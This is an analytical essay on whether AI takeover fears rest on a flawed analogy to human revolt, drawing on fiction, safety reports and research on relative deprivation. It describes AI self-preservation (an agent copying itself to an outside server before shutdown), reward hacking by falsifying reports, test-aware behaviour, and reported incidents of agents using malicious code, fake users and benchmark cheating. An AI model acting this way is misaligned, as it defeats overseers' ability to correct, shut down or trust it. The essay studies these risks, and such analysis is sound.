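# Do Popular AI Takeover Narratives Rest on a Flawed Analogy to Human Revolt?

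## The argument and its terms

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, by force, deception or other means. Writers have told stories about such events for more than a century, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to the *Terminator* films, and researchers now debate whether one could happen. In many of the stories, as in a human revolt, the machines work for masters, come to resent it, and rebel. Some critics dismiss the danger because of this resemblance, reasoning that a machine without feelings can't resent its treatment and so has no reason to rebel.

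Researchers also use related terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It separates active cases, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive ones, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. A takeover is closest to the active case, and it need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes "permanent disempowerment", in which people may survive and even prosper but have lost all meaningful influence over the course of civilization, with no realistic way to regain it.

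### How developers make a language model and an agent

The AI systems at the centre of the debate are mostly large language models, programs that produce text. Developers train them in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the program works through an enormous body of human writing and repeatedly guesses what comes next. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the program so that later guesses improve. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a model that had only been through pre-training a story to complete. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm one. To continue it sensibly, a program needs more than grammar; it must keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and his co-authors, who work on the Claude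 models at the AI company Anthropic, use the word "persona" for a character that a language model has learned to act out in this way.

In post-training, developers give the model requests and reward the answers they prefer, which makes similar answers more likely in future. This produces an assistant with a fairly steady character. Developers don't write a goal directly into the program in either phase. They reward behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing AI to collect a coin that always lay in one place. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

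An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers usually build one by combining a language model with software that lets it plan and use tools, such as an email account or a program for running code.

### Goals, resistance and grievance

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. Suppose a firm has an agent whose final goal is to see that suppliers get paid on time. Getting the password to the firm's bank account would be an instrumental goal. "Wants" doesn't imply feelings here. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue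 pursued victory tenaciously and found moves that Kasparov thought wonderfully human, but it had no passion for chess.

Resistance is AI behaviour that hinders people from stopping, correcting or replacing the AI. Lying to an operator and disabling a monitoring program both count. The definition leaves out motive because the dispute is about motive.

A grievance combines a judgment that one is treated worse than one deserves with anger or resentment about it. The judgment and the emotion usually occur together in people, but they might not in a machine. A good deal of confusion about whether AI "could resent us" comes from treating them as the same thing.

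### One agent, three explanations

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One evening the agent reads an email from its manager saying that the firm will shut it down at nine the next morning and install a newer system. During the night, the agent copies itself to a server outside the firm. The literature often mixes three explanations for why the agent does this.

On the grievance model, the agent resists because it resents how the firm treats it. It thinks it deserved better after a year of faultless work, and it makes the copy out of anger.

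On the instrumental model, the agent resists because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals. It cannot pay anyone after nine o'clock if it is no longer running, so it makes the copy. It would do the same however kindly its manager treated it.

On the imitation model, the agent resists because it has learned from human writing how a wronged or threatened character behaves. An AI that discovers its makers are about to replace it is a stock character in fiction, and an escape is a likely next scene.

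Each of these models has serious proponents. FAMU's *Sci-Fi AI*, a post on the website of Florida A&M University, states the grievance model, saying that if people create a slave race on a par with themselves, it will probably rebel, as enslaved humans have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a version of the instrumental model, in which AI systems tend to preserve their options and acquire resources whatever their goals are. Marks and colleagues give a version of the imitation model. A language model that has learned to play a human-like assistant may infer that such a character would resent mistreatment, and may then act out that resentment, even to the point of sabotaging its developer. They think this could happen whether or not the assistant is conscious.

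None of the accounts makes the copying inevitable. A contented agent would have no grievance. Human writing also contains characters who step aside gracefully. An agent that cares only that the suppliers get paid has little reason to object if it expects the newer system to pay them just as well. Sienicki and Sienicki write that continued operation can acquire instrumental value, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must resist.

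### The argument in four steps

The case for dismissing takeover as a projection of human revolt runs as follows.

1. Popular takeover stories depict a revolt of the oppressed.
2. Humans revolt because of grievance.
3. AI systems have no grievances.
4. So fear of an AI takeover is unfounded.

Hardly anyone states the argument so bluntly, but similar arguments are common. The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* attributes the fear that AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged to human projection because, it says, AI does not feel, want or fear. In *Will AI overthrow its capitalist overlords?*, the journalist Noah Berlatsky interpreted the alarm over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had scolded and seemed to threaten its users, as fear of a worker revolution. Berlatsky took it as common knowledge that Bing had no mind and was not scheming. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador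 and the computer scientist Yann LeCun in Scientific American, argues that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together in primates because natural selection joined them, and that AI never went through natural selection.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Step 1 is a claim about fiction, so supporting it requires reading many stories. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in The Conversation's *AI slaves*, found that the master-slave relationship was the dominant theme in accounts of AI. But not all famous stories fit. Zador and LeCun themselves describe HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as turning on its crew to preserve itself, which is quite different from protesting against servitude.

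Step 2 is a social science claim, and even perfect evidence for it would describe only humans. To support it, a researcher has to compare people with grievances who revolted with people who had the same grievances and did not, then show that grievance explains the difference better than other factors, such as a weak government or a strong organization.

Step 3 is about machine minds, and what a system writes about its feelings is nearly worthless as evidence here. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* quotes an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that left its successor a note including the words "remember the feeling of having no voice". A system that felt wronged might write that, but so might one that felt nothing and had read many complaints by people who felt wronged. Better evidence would have to come from the system's inner workings, and interpreting it would require a theory of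 which inner states amount to a feeling. Anyone who is sure that AI has grievances, or sure that it has none, needs such a theory.

To support step 4, the evidence has to cover every route to a takeover. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. Grievance bears only on propensity, and is one of several possible sources of it. A person might deliberately instruct a system to undermine control, or training might instil a goal that nobody intended, as with the coin. A critic could still defend step 4 by arguing that AI will never be capable enough, or that people will never give it the necessary access, but neither argument depends on the analogy to revolt or resentment.

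### The gap before the conclusion

Suppose steps 1 to 3 are all true. Step 4 still does not follow. From "a being with a grievance will resist" and "this being has no grievance", nobody can conclude "this being will not resist", any more than someone who learns that it has not rained can conclude that the grass is dry. A sprinkler may have been on. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent. Write *R* for the event that an AI resists and *G* for its having a grievance:

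$$P(R) = P(R \mid G)\,P(G) + P(R \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)$$

If the probability of a grievance is zero, the first term drops out and leaves *P*(*R* | not *G*), the chance that an AI with no grievance resists anyway. Steps 1 to 3 give no estimate of that chance. The instrumental and imitation models are both reasons to think it may be well above zero.

To close the gap, a critic needs a further premise, that AI systems would resist *only* out of grievance. Zador and LeCun come closer than most to supplying such a premise, because their argument would also rule out an inborn urge to survive or dominate. They write that intelligence in AI can serve whatever goals people set for it. But the agent in the example is serving a goal that people set, and it copies itself to keep paying suppliers, not out of instinct.

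Explaining where the fear comes from cannot close the gap either. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent traced the takeover story to human intuition. In her account, people sort the world into inert objects and agents with minds, and a thinking machine makes them uncomfortable because it fits neither category. They resolve the discomfort by assuming that it has a mind, and then that it is a threat. She may well be right, but she conceded that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She also held that such scenarios were "nowhere in sight", partly because Siri could not list restaurants other than McDonald's, and that evidence is now out of date. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, since even a fear of burglars that came from a film may be justified.

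Where an idea comes from has some bearing on how confident people should be in it. In a discussion of *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor observed that a person who finds an idea credible largely because of science fiction is probably making a mistake, since faster-than-light ships and teleportation are familiar from fiction too. Such a person should give up the confidence that came from fiction and use other evidence to judge whether the idea is true.

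Some of the people most worried about AI already separate the risk of takeover from the idea of a human-like revolt. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a supplement which concludes that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, gives the claim that overworked and unpaid AIs will turn vengeful as an example of bad reasoning, even though that claim favours its conclusion. It instead expects AI systems to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing other goals or as a means to them. That forecast may be wrong, but the objection that machines cannot feel resentment does not apply to it.

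### What survives, and why motive matters

A more modest conclusion is that the stories mislead people about the causes of resistance, its warning signs and its remedies. This needs much less support, and someone can accept it while thinking a takeover very likely or very unlikely. Yudkowsky makes a similar case in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argues that a discussion that starts from *The Matrix* becomes a contest of us against them, and people ask who will win rather than how many kinds of mind engineers could build or how much depends on the way they build the first ones.

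Once the copy is on the outside server, the engineer who has to cut off access that night hardly needs to know the agent's motive, but the firm does the next morning, when it decides what to do with its other agents. If the agent acted from grievance, better treatment might help, and complaints beforehand would be a useful warning. If it acted to protect its goal, better treatment wouldn't help, and the agent had good reason to stay quiet and cooperative until it acted. If it was playing a role, a plainer email might have prompted a different one.

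There is experimental evidence that the reason for an action affects what a model does later. When researchers trained language models on examples of insecure computer code, the models expressed wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the requests in the training examples to ask openly for insecure code, that effect disappeared, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The first child learns to bully and the second learns to act, although their movements may be almost identical.

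The motive of a present system is often hard to establish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Several of the studies reported strategic deception, but the review could not determine whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts. The two explanations support different forecasts. A model that deceives in pursuit of a goal will probably do it better as it grows more capable, whereas one that matches patterns may stop when the prompt changes, or may start again when an ordinary email resembles a story that triggers the pattern.

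## What popular takeover stories say about motive

Step 1 of the argument, that popular takeover stories depict a revolt of the oppressed, is true of *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", but much less true of the famous films that came after it. The machines in these stories turn on people mainly because they resent their servitude, want to stop people from switching them off, or have conflicting orders.

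### Slaves who revolt

*R.U.R.* fits the stereotype best. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and Singler writes in The Conversation that Čapek deliberately portrayed his robots as slaves in conflict with their masters. A factory makes them out of synthetic flesh and sells them as workers. For years they feel nothing about it. Then Helena Glory, a visitor who pities them, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make them more like people, and some become irritable and defiant. One of these, Radius, tells her that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. He complains that humans only give orders, while robots can do everything. The robots eventually kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

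Even in *R.U.R.*, servitude alone doesn't start the revolt. The robots served quietly until a scientist changed how he made them, and governments had armed them to fight wars. When Alquist asks near the end why the robots killed everyone, one answers that they had to kill and rule to be like people, and tells him to read history. That answer is closer to the imitation model than to the grievance model.

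In *Blade Runner* (1982), a corporation manufactures "replicants", artificial humans who do slave labour in space colonies and die after four years. A few of them mutiny and travel to Earth. Their leader, Roy Batty, has a grievance, and tells the policeman hunting him that to live in fear is to be a slave. But he came to Earth to extend his life. He asks the head of the corporation to do this, learns that it's impossible, and kills him. Batty shows no interest in governing anybody, and he saves the policeman's life shortly before dying.

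### Machines that people try to switch off

Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films, is a harder case. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future says that people trusted it to run their defences, but it "got smart" and saw all people as a threat, not only those on the other side. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that its operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to shut it down. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack would kill its enemies at home.

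Neither of the first two Terminator films suggests that Skynet minded taking orders, although it could be called a slave because the military owned and commanded it. Self-defence fits better, at least in the second film, but exterminating humanity goes far beyond preventing one shutdown. The first film also allows a more mundane reading, in which engineers built a machine to identify and destroy threats, and it applied a broader definition of "threat" than they had intended.

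In *The Matrix* (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus admits that nobody knows whether humans or machines struck first. Humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines now farm humans for energy. Most of the machines seem to want only the energy, but Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulated world where the humans live, tells the captive Morpheus that he can't stand the smell of people and has to get out. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the film to show how two mistakes can occur in one thought. A writer first assumes that machines must be cold and logical inside, and then that they will be disgusted by messy human emotions, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

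*The Second Renaissance* (2003), an animated prequel, supplies the missing history. A household robot kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and says in court that it did not want to die. The authorities respond by destroying robots of the same kind. The surviving robots set up their own country, whose industry outcompetes everyone else's. Human governments blockade it, reject its petition to join the United Nations, and finally bomb it. The machines' first violent act is self-defence, but by the time the war begins they have suffered many other wrongs. Of all these films, this one is the most like the history of a human revolt.

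### HAL's reasons

HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is on good terms with its crew at first. When a television interviewer asks whether depending on people frustrates it, HAL says it enjoys working with them. After it wrongly predicts that a part will fail, two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, go where it can't hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues. When Bowman demands to be let back into the ship, HAL refuses, saying that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize and that it knows he and Poole planned to disconnect it.

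Critics explain HAL's killings in different ways. RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem and What It Portends for the Future* (2026) presents them as a way of protecting the mission, not as evil. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, focuses on the later scene in which HAL pleads with Bowman and says it is afraid as he removes its memory modules. Boudry sees in this a desire for self-preservation, or an uncannily good performance of one. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside the film, gave a third explanation. HAL's makers had designed it to report information truthfully, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. HAL began to malfunction because it could not do both.

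These explanations are compatible. HAL may have feared disconnection, and like the supplier-paying agent, it would have had a reason to prevent it even without that fear. But no version of the story requires HAL to think the crew had treated it unfairly before they planned to disconnect it.

### What researchers have found in the stories

Fewer of these stories combine servitude and takeover than step 1 implies. *R.U.R.* has both, and *The Second Renaissance* comes close. But the replicants are slaves who do not take over, and Skynet takes over without ever objecting to its work. These are only a few well-known stories, though, and a different selection could give a different result.

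Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) reads robot uprisings against the long history of slave revolts, using *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016), in which people building Plato's ideal city discover that their robot workers can think. Dihal argues that giving a machine muscle power doesn't raise the ethical questions that giving it a mind does, and that intelligent machines might be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were. This argument is mainly about justice and what the stories can teach people about human slavery, and it doesn't predict what real machines will do. Because the three cases were chosen for their bearing on slavery, they also can't show how common the theme is in fiction as a whole.

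In a much broader survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Dihal sorted what they found in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair "dominance" and "uprising". In their view, whether the hope or the fear comes true in each pair depends on control.

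Cave and Dihal pair the fear of uprising with the hope for power over others. Skynet fits that pairing well, because the military built it to defeat an enemy. If the slave revolt were the model for all uprisings, one would expect the fear to be paired with the hope for a life free of work, since that is what slaves gave their owners. Their categories don't settle step 1, however, because they describe what people hope for and fear, and a story belongs under "uprising" whether its machines are vengeful, frightened or badly instructed.

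Opinion surveys have the same limitation. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put the eight hopes and fears to the British public in *'Scary robots'* (2019), and people were more excited than worried about only two of them, an easier life and a longer one. Someone worried about an uprising might be picturing Radius, Skynet or something from a research paper. No published survey appears to have asked people why they think an AI would turn on its makers, so it is unclear whether the public holds the theory of motive that critics attribute to it.

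### The charge of projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known of the critics. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that takeover scenarios "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) reports his further suggestion that AI might just as naturally develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

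Pinker's "masters" belong to the story of a slave revolt, but his "alpha male" belongs to a different story. A rebelling slave wants to be free of someone, while an alpha male wants to be above everyone and may have no complaint about how he is treated. Zador and LeCun's article in Scientific American is also about the alpha male. According to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, they added that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, discusses the common warning that superintelligent AI could leave people as powerless as gorillas now are before humans. Like Zador and LeCun, he replies that natural selection shaped humans and gorillas but not AI. Two equally intelligent beings may have quite different aims, or they may have none and might do nothing.

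Some people do make the mistake of inferring AI's motives from those of living things. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling the World Economic Forum that in four billion years of evolution "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He added that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. The first claim is about organisms, so it can't by itself support a forecast about software.

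The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between developers already subjects AI systems to a kind of natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, disputes this. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* summarizes their case that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals, because designers decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones.

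Domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A farmer who breeds for docility can watch the cattle every day, and cattle don't work out that they are being selected and change their behaviour. AI systems can sometimes recognize a test and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Selection then favours systems that look obedient when someone is checking, some of which will really be obedient.

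### The reply: indifference instead of ambition

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people project human motives onto other minds. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they note that old pulp magazine covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women, but never men carrying off giant bugs. The illustrators presumably had no theory of how a giant insect could evolve an attraction to women. They imagined being the alien, found the woman attractive, and didn't question whether the alien would.

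Yudkowsky and Soares also accept Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't determine goals, but while he sees no reason for a clever machine to want power over people, they see no reason for it to care what happens to them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that superhuman AI will very probably pursue goals, that they will very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares attributed the danger to "weird alien drives".

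The two also answer the inference that a machine without a drive to dominate won't end up dominant. In 1989, eight years before he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous, because no program would have intuition or imagination. He was largely right about what Deep Blue would lack, but it won by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A person without ambition seldom acquires power, just as a person without intuition seldom becomes a grandmaster, but a machine might reach either result by another route. The chess example shows only that such routes can exist, not that one leads to world domination.

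Strange motives don't have to be dangerous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, an accountant may keep honest books for reasons that a client would find bizarre. If Carlsmith is right, safety depends on whether an AI still behaves well in situations where bad behaviour would be catastrophic. That is hard to test in advance because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over.

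### Christiano's warning

Christiano delivered the annual Hinton Lectures on AI risk in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI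 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

The reasoning behind these numbers is about how AI is trained, not how people treat it. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and the series' host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid because it gives a system an incentive to score well and doesn't teach it to help people. Suppose a developer trains the supplier-paying agent by rewarding it for monthly reports with no late payments. The agent can produce such a report by paying on time or by altering the report. If the graders don't notice the alterations, training strengthens both habits. Anyone who checks the figures could then keep the agent from getting its reward, no matter how politely they treat it.

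Christiano gave a real example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers became an obstacle, the agent invented a user to vouch for the code and pressure them. The maintainers had done nothing to the agent that a human would resent.

An agent that cheats to finish one task would need much greater capabilities to become one that tries to run the world. It would also need either much broader goals or a task it could be sure of completing only by taking control. Christiano thinks AI may develop this far soon, but people who accept the account of motive can reasonably doubt the timetable. Hinton gave a similar account of motive in September, saying that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI'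 explains how humanity could end*).

The takeover Christiano described doesn't look much like *The Terminator* either, since in the films it is usually obvious who is on which side. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company.

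### Nicholas in Hell

Some people who worry about AI takeover still compare AIs to slaves. The blogger Scott Alexander made the best recent use of the comparison in 2026, in reply to the economics blogger Nicholas Decker. Decker had compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe. He wrote that there is no grand theory of why planes crash, that engineers fix metal fatigue when they find it, and that AI developers will likewise fix each problem as it appears.

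Alexander imagines that Decker falls into Hell, where demons enslave him. They are strong, but most are less intelligent than he is and all are far slower, so a task that takes him a minute takes them hours. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, until he stops doing both. Then he learns that they plan to make ten million copies of him and his friends, give the copies superhuman strength and let them into the demons' own realm, although there are only about ten thousand demons. He asks whether they fear a revolt. One replies that beatings have always worked so far. Another says that they can learn to control stronger slaves only by experimenting on them, and a third trusts insurance companies to make slave traders careful. When Decker asks whether the copies won't obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong, the third demon clubs him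 and announces that Decker no longer wants to revolt.

The setting is full of cruelty, but Nicholas's reasoning doesn't depend on it. He wants something he can't have while the demons control him. He obeys because the consequences of disobeying are too severe, and they will be minor once the copies are stronger than the demons. If he bore the demons no grudge, and even thought a beating was a fair punishment for a mistake, but wanted to go home to his family, he would still have the same reason to leave at the same moment. Resentment could add revenge to his aims and might make him act sooner. He doesn't even need to value freedom for its own sake, since he might only want to finish a novel that the demons would never let him finish.

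The story depends on the beatings failing to change what he wants. Readers readily accept this because they know that punishment rarely stops a person from wanting to go home. It is much less clear that the same holds for AI, since training alters the system itself. Alexander anticipates this objection and answers that nobody knows in detail what such training alters. A child punished for stealing cookies may come to believe that stealing is wrong, become afraid of punishment, or learn not to get caught. If developers reward success on tests, some of them impossible, and penalize only the cheating they detect, he expects the third lesson to be common. He cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents worked together to cheat on a benchmark and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were pursuing a better score, not freedom. He also allows that training might instil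 something deeper, as some slaves died defending their masters during revolts. He concludes that AI lies somewhere between an aeroplane and a person, and that anyone with a plan for controlling it should ask whether the plan would work on themselves.

### The slaveholder's evidence

In an anonymous satire on the forum LessWrong, an ancient Babylonian slave owner insists that his slaves are tools and an extension of his will. He says they never suggest improvements because if they reaped the grain twice as fast, he would only make them sow twice as much. He doesn't notice that he has described people with their own interests and good reason to hide their ideas from him. He regards escapes as fits of madness and says runaways never get far because they can't survive alone. He also claims that only people who listen to poets think slaves will one day overthrow their masters.

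Everything he has seen is what he would see if his slaves longed to be free and had no good opportunity. Write *W* for "they want to be free" and *O* for "they obey while they are weak". The odds that he should give to *W* after watching them are

$$\frac{P(W \mid O)}{P(\text{not } W \mid O)} = \frac{P(O \mid W)}{P(O \mid \text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)}$$

If slaves who want freedom obey on 95 days in 100, and slaves who don't want it obey on 99, the first fraction on the right is about 0.96, so a day of obedience should barely change the Babylonian's mind. Likewise, a weak AI's good behaviour should barely change anyone's mind about whether a strong one will behave well. But the satire gives no reason to think that *W* is true of AI. The Babylonian would be right to expect no revolt from a hammer, because *W* is false of it.

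In a related objection, one commenter argued that slaves were human, with long-term goals that came from inborn drives and upbringing, whereas an AI gets its goals from a very different kind of training. An AI might therefore turn against people in circumstances very unlike those that drive humans to revolt, or never do so if its developers managed to give it the right goals.

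## Grievance and status comparison: could an AI feel wronged?

The case for dismissing AI takeover assumes that people revolt out of grievance and that AI systems have no grievances. Social scientists have studied the first assumption for about eighty years and found that people's anger depends less on how little they have than on what they compare it with. Their definitions also let us say fairly precisely what a grievance in an AI would consist of.

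### Promotion in the wartime army

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer ran the US Army's surveys of its soldiers. One question asked whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Men in the air corps were more pessimistic than military police, and well-educated soldiers were more pessimistic than poorly educated ones. Yet airmen and well-educated soldiers were more likely to be promoted (Harvard Magazine, 2019).

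In *The American Soldier* (1949), Stouffer and his colleagues called their explanation "relative deprivation". An airman still waiting for promotion compared himself with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted, while a military policeman compared himself with other policemen, few of whom had. *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015) describes a similar puzzle about Black soldiers, who were more satisfied in camps in the segregated South than in the North. Stouffer reasoned that those in the South compared themselves with Black civilians nearby. Sociologists use the term "reference group" for the people with whom someone compares their own position.

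Stouffer thought of this explanation after seeing the answers, and his surveys did not measure the comparisons. Later researchers had to invent their own measures and came up with hundreds, some of which conflict.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined the idea more strictly in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He considered a person relatively deprived of something, X, when four conditions hold.

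1. The person does not have X.
2. The person sees others as having X, or sees their own past or expected future self as having it.
3. The person wants X.
4. The person thinks it feasible that they should have X.

A person can be relatively deprived even if her comparison is mistaken, as when she wrongly believes that her colleagues earn more than she does. The fourth condition explains why few people resent not being king.

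Runciman also distinguished deprivation people feel on their own behalf from deprivation they feel on behalf of a group. For example, a nurse may be content with her own salary but furious about how much nurses in general earn.

Psychologists now usually include a sense of entitlement and an emotion in the definition of relative deprivation. In Pettigrew's account, relative deprivation requires three steps. People first make a comparison, then judge that they or their group are at a disadvantage, and then see the disadvantage as unfair and feel angry resentment. Someone who thinks a colleague deserves her higher salary may notice the gap every month without resenting it.

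### A better-off group that is angrier

The political scientist Ted Gurr put entitlement at the centre of his theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He compared the goods and conditions that people believe they are entitled to, their "value expectations" ($V_e$), with those they think they can get and keep, their "value capabilities" ($V_c$). Deprivation is the gap:

$$D = V_e - V_c$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of military policemen and 50% of airmen are promoted each year. The policemen have seen few comrades rise and think a capable man deserves a 25% chance. The airmen have seen many rise and think he deserves an 80% chance. If both groups know their real odds, the gap between the chance they have and the chance they think a capable man deserves is 5 points for the policemen and 30 points for the airmen. The airmen's gap is six times as large even though their chances are two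 and a half times as good.

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon tried to show how better opportunities could produce more disappointment even if everyone made sensible decisions. Suppose 20 soldiers can each pay $10 for a course. Promotion is worth $40, and the army chooses whom to promote at random from those who took the course. If there is one vacancy, the course is worth taking as long as no more than four soldiers take it, since a one-in-four chance of $40 is worth $10. If four take it, one is promoted and three have paid for nothing. If there are five vacancies, the course is worth taking even if all 20 soldiers take it, and 15 of them will then have paid for nothing.

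Experiments have given Boudon's mechanism little support. When Otten (2023) added people's dislike of ending up behind others to the model in *The logic of relative frustration revisited*, the effect became much weaker. Data from several experiments showed no significant rise in relative deprivation as opportunities improved. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024) also found a result contrary to Boudon's prediction in an online experiment with 2,114 people, who could express their frustration by paying to destroy part of another player's winnings. A better-off group can be angrier than a worse-off one, but improving people's chances doesn't reliably make them angry.

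### Revolt after good years

In 1962, the political scientist James Davies argued that changing expectations explain when revolutions happen. In his account, people grow used to improvement and come to expect more of it. When it slows or reverses, they compare their lives with the ones they had expected. Suppose a family's income rises by 10 a year from 100 to 150, then stays there for two years. The family earns 50% more than when it started, but it had expected to earn 170. The theory became known as the J-curve because, on a graph, expectations keep rising while reality flattens or falls.

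Davies's cases included the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Pettigrew adds the American urban riots of the 1960s, which followed a period of economic and political gains for African Americans. But cases like these can't show how often the same pattern occurs without a revolt. David Snyder and Charles Tilly found that the J-curve did not fit collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

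The French data don't refute relative deprivation either, because they describe the whole country, and resentment is a state of individuals. A year with high unemployment may also be a year with many riots even if most of the rioters have jobs. Drawing conclusions about individuals from such totals is called the ecological fallacy. Davies regretted having to rely on crude indices such as strikes and employment rates, and would have preferred interviews.

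### How well deprivation predicts protest

The best summary of the evidence on individuals is *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, which pools the results of 210 studies covering 186,073 people. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues selected these from more than 860 studies. Most of the studies they left out had not directly measured how people compared their position with someone else's.

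Across 99 tests, the average correlation between relative deprivation and collective behaviour was 0.148. If half of a population felt deprived and half of it protested, a correlation of that size would mean that about 57 of every 100 deprived people protested, compared with 43 of every 100 others. "Collective behaviour" is a broad category here, which includes signing a petition and approving of political violence as well as taking part in a strike or riot.

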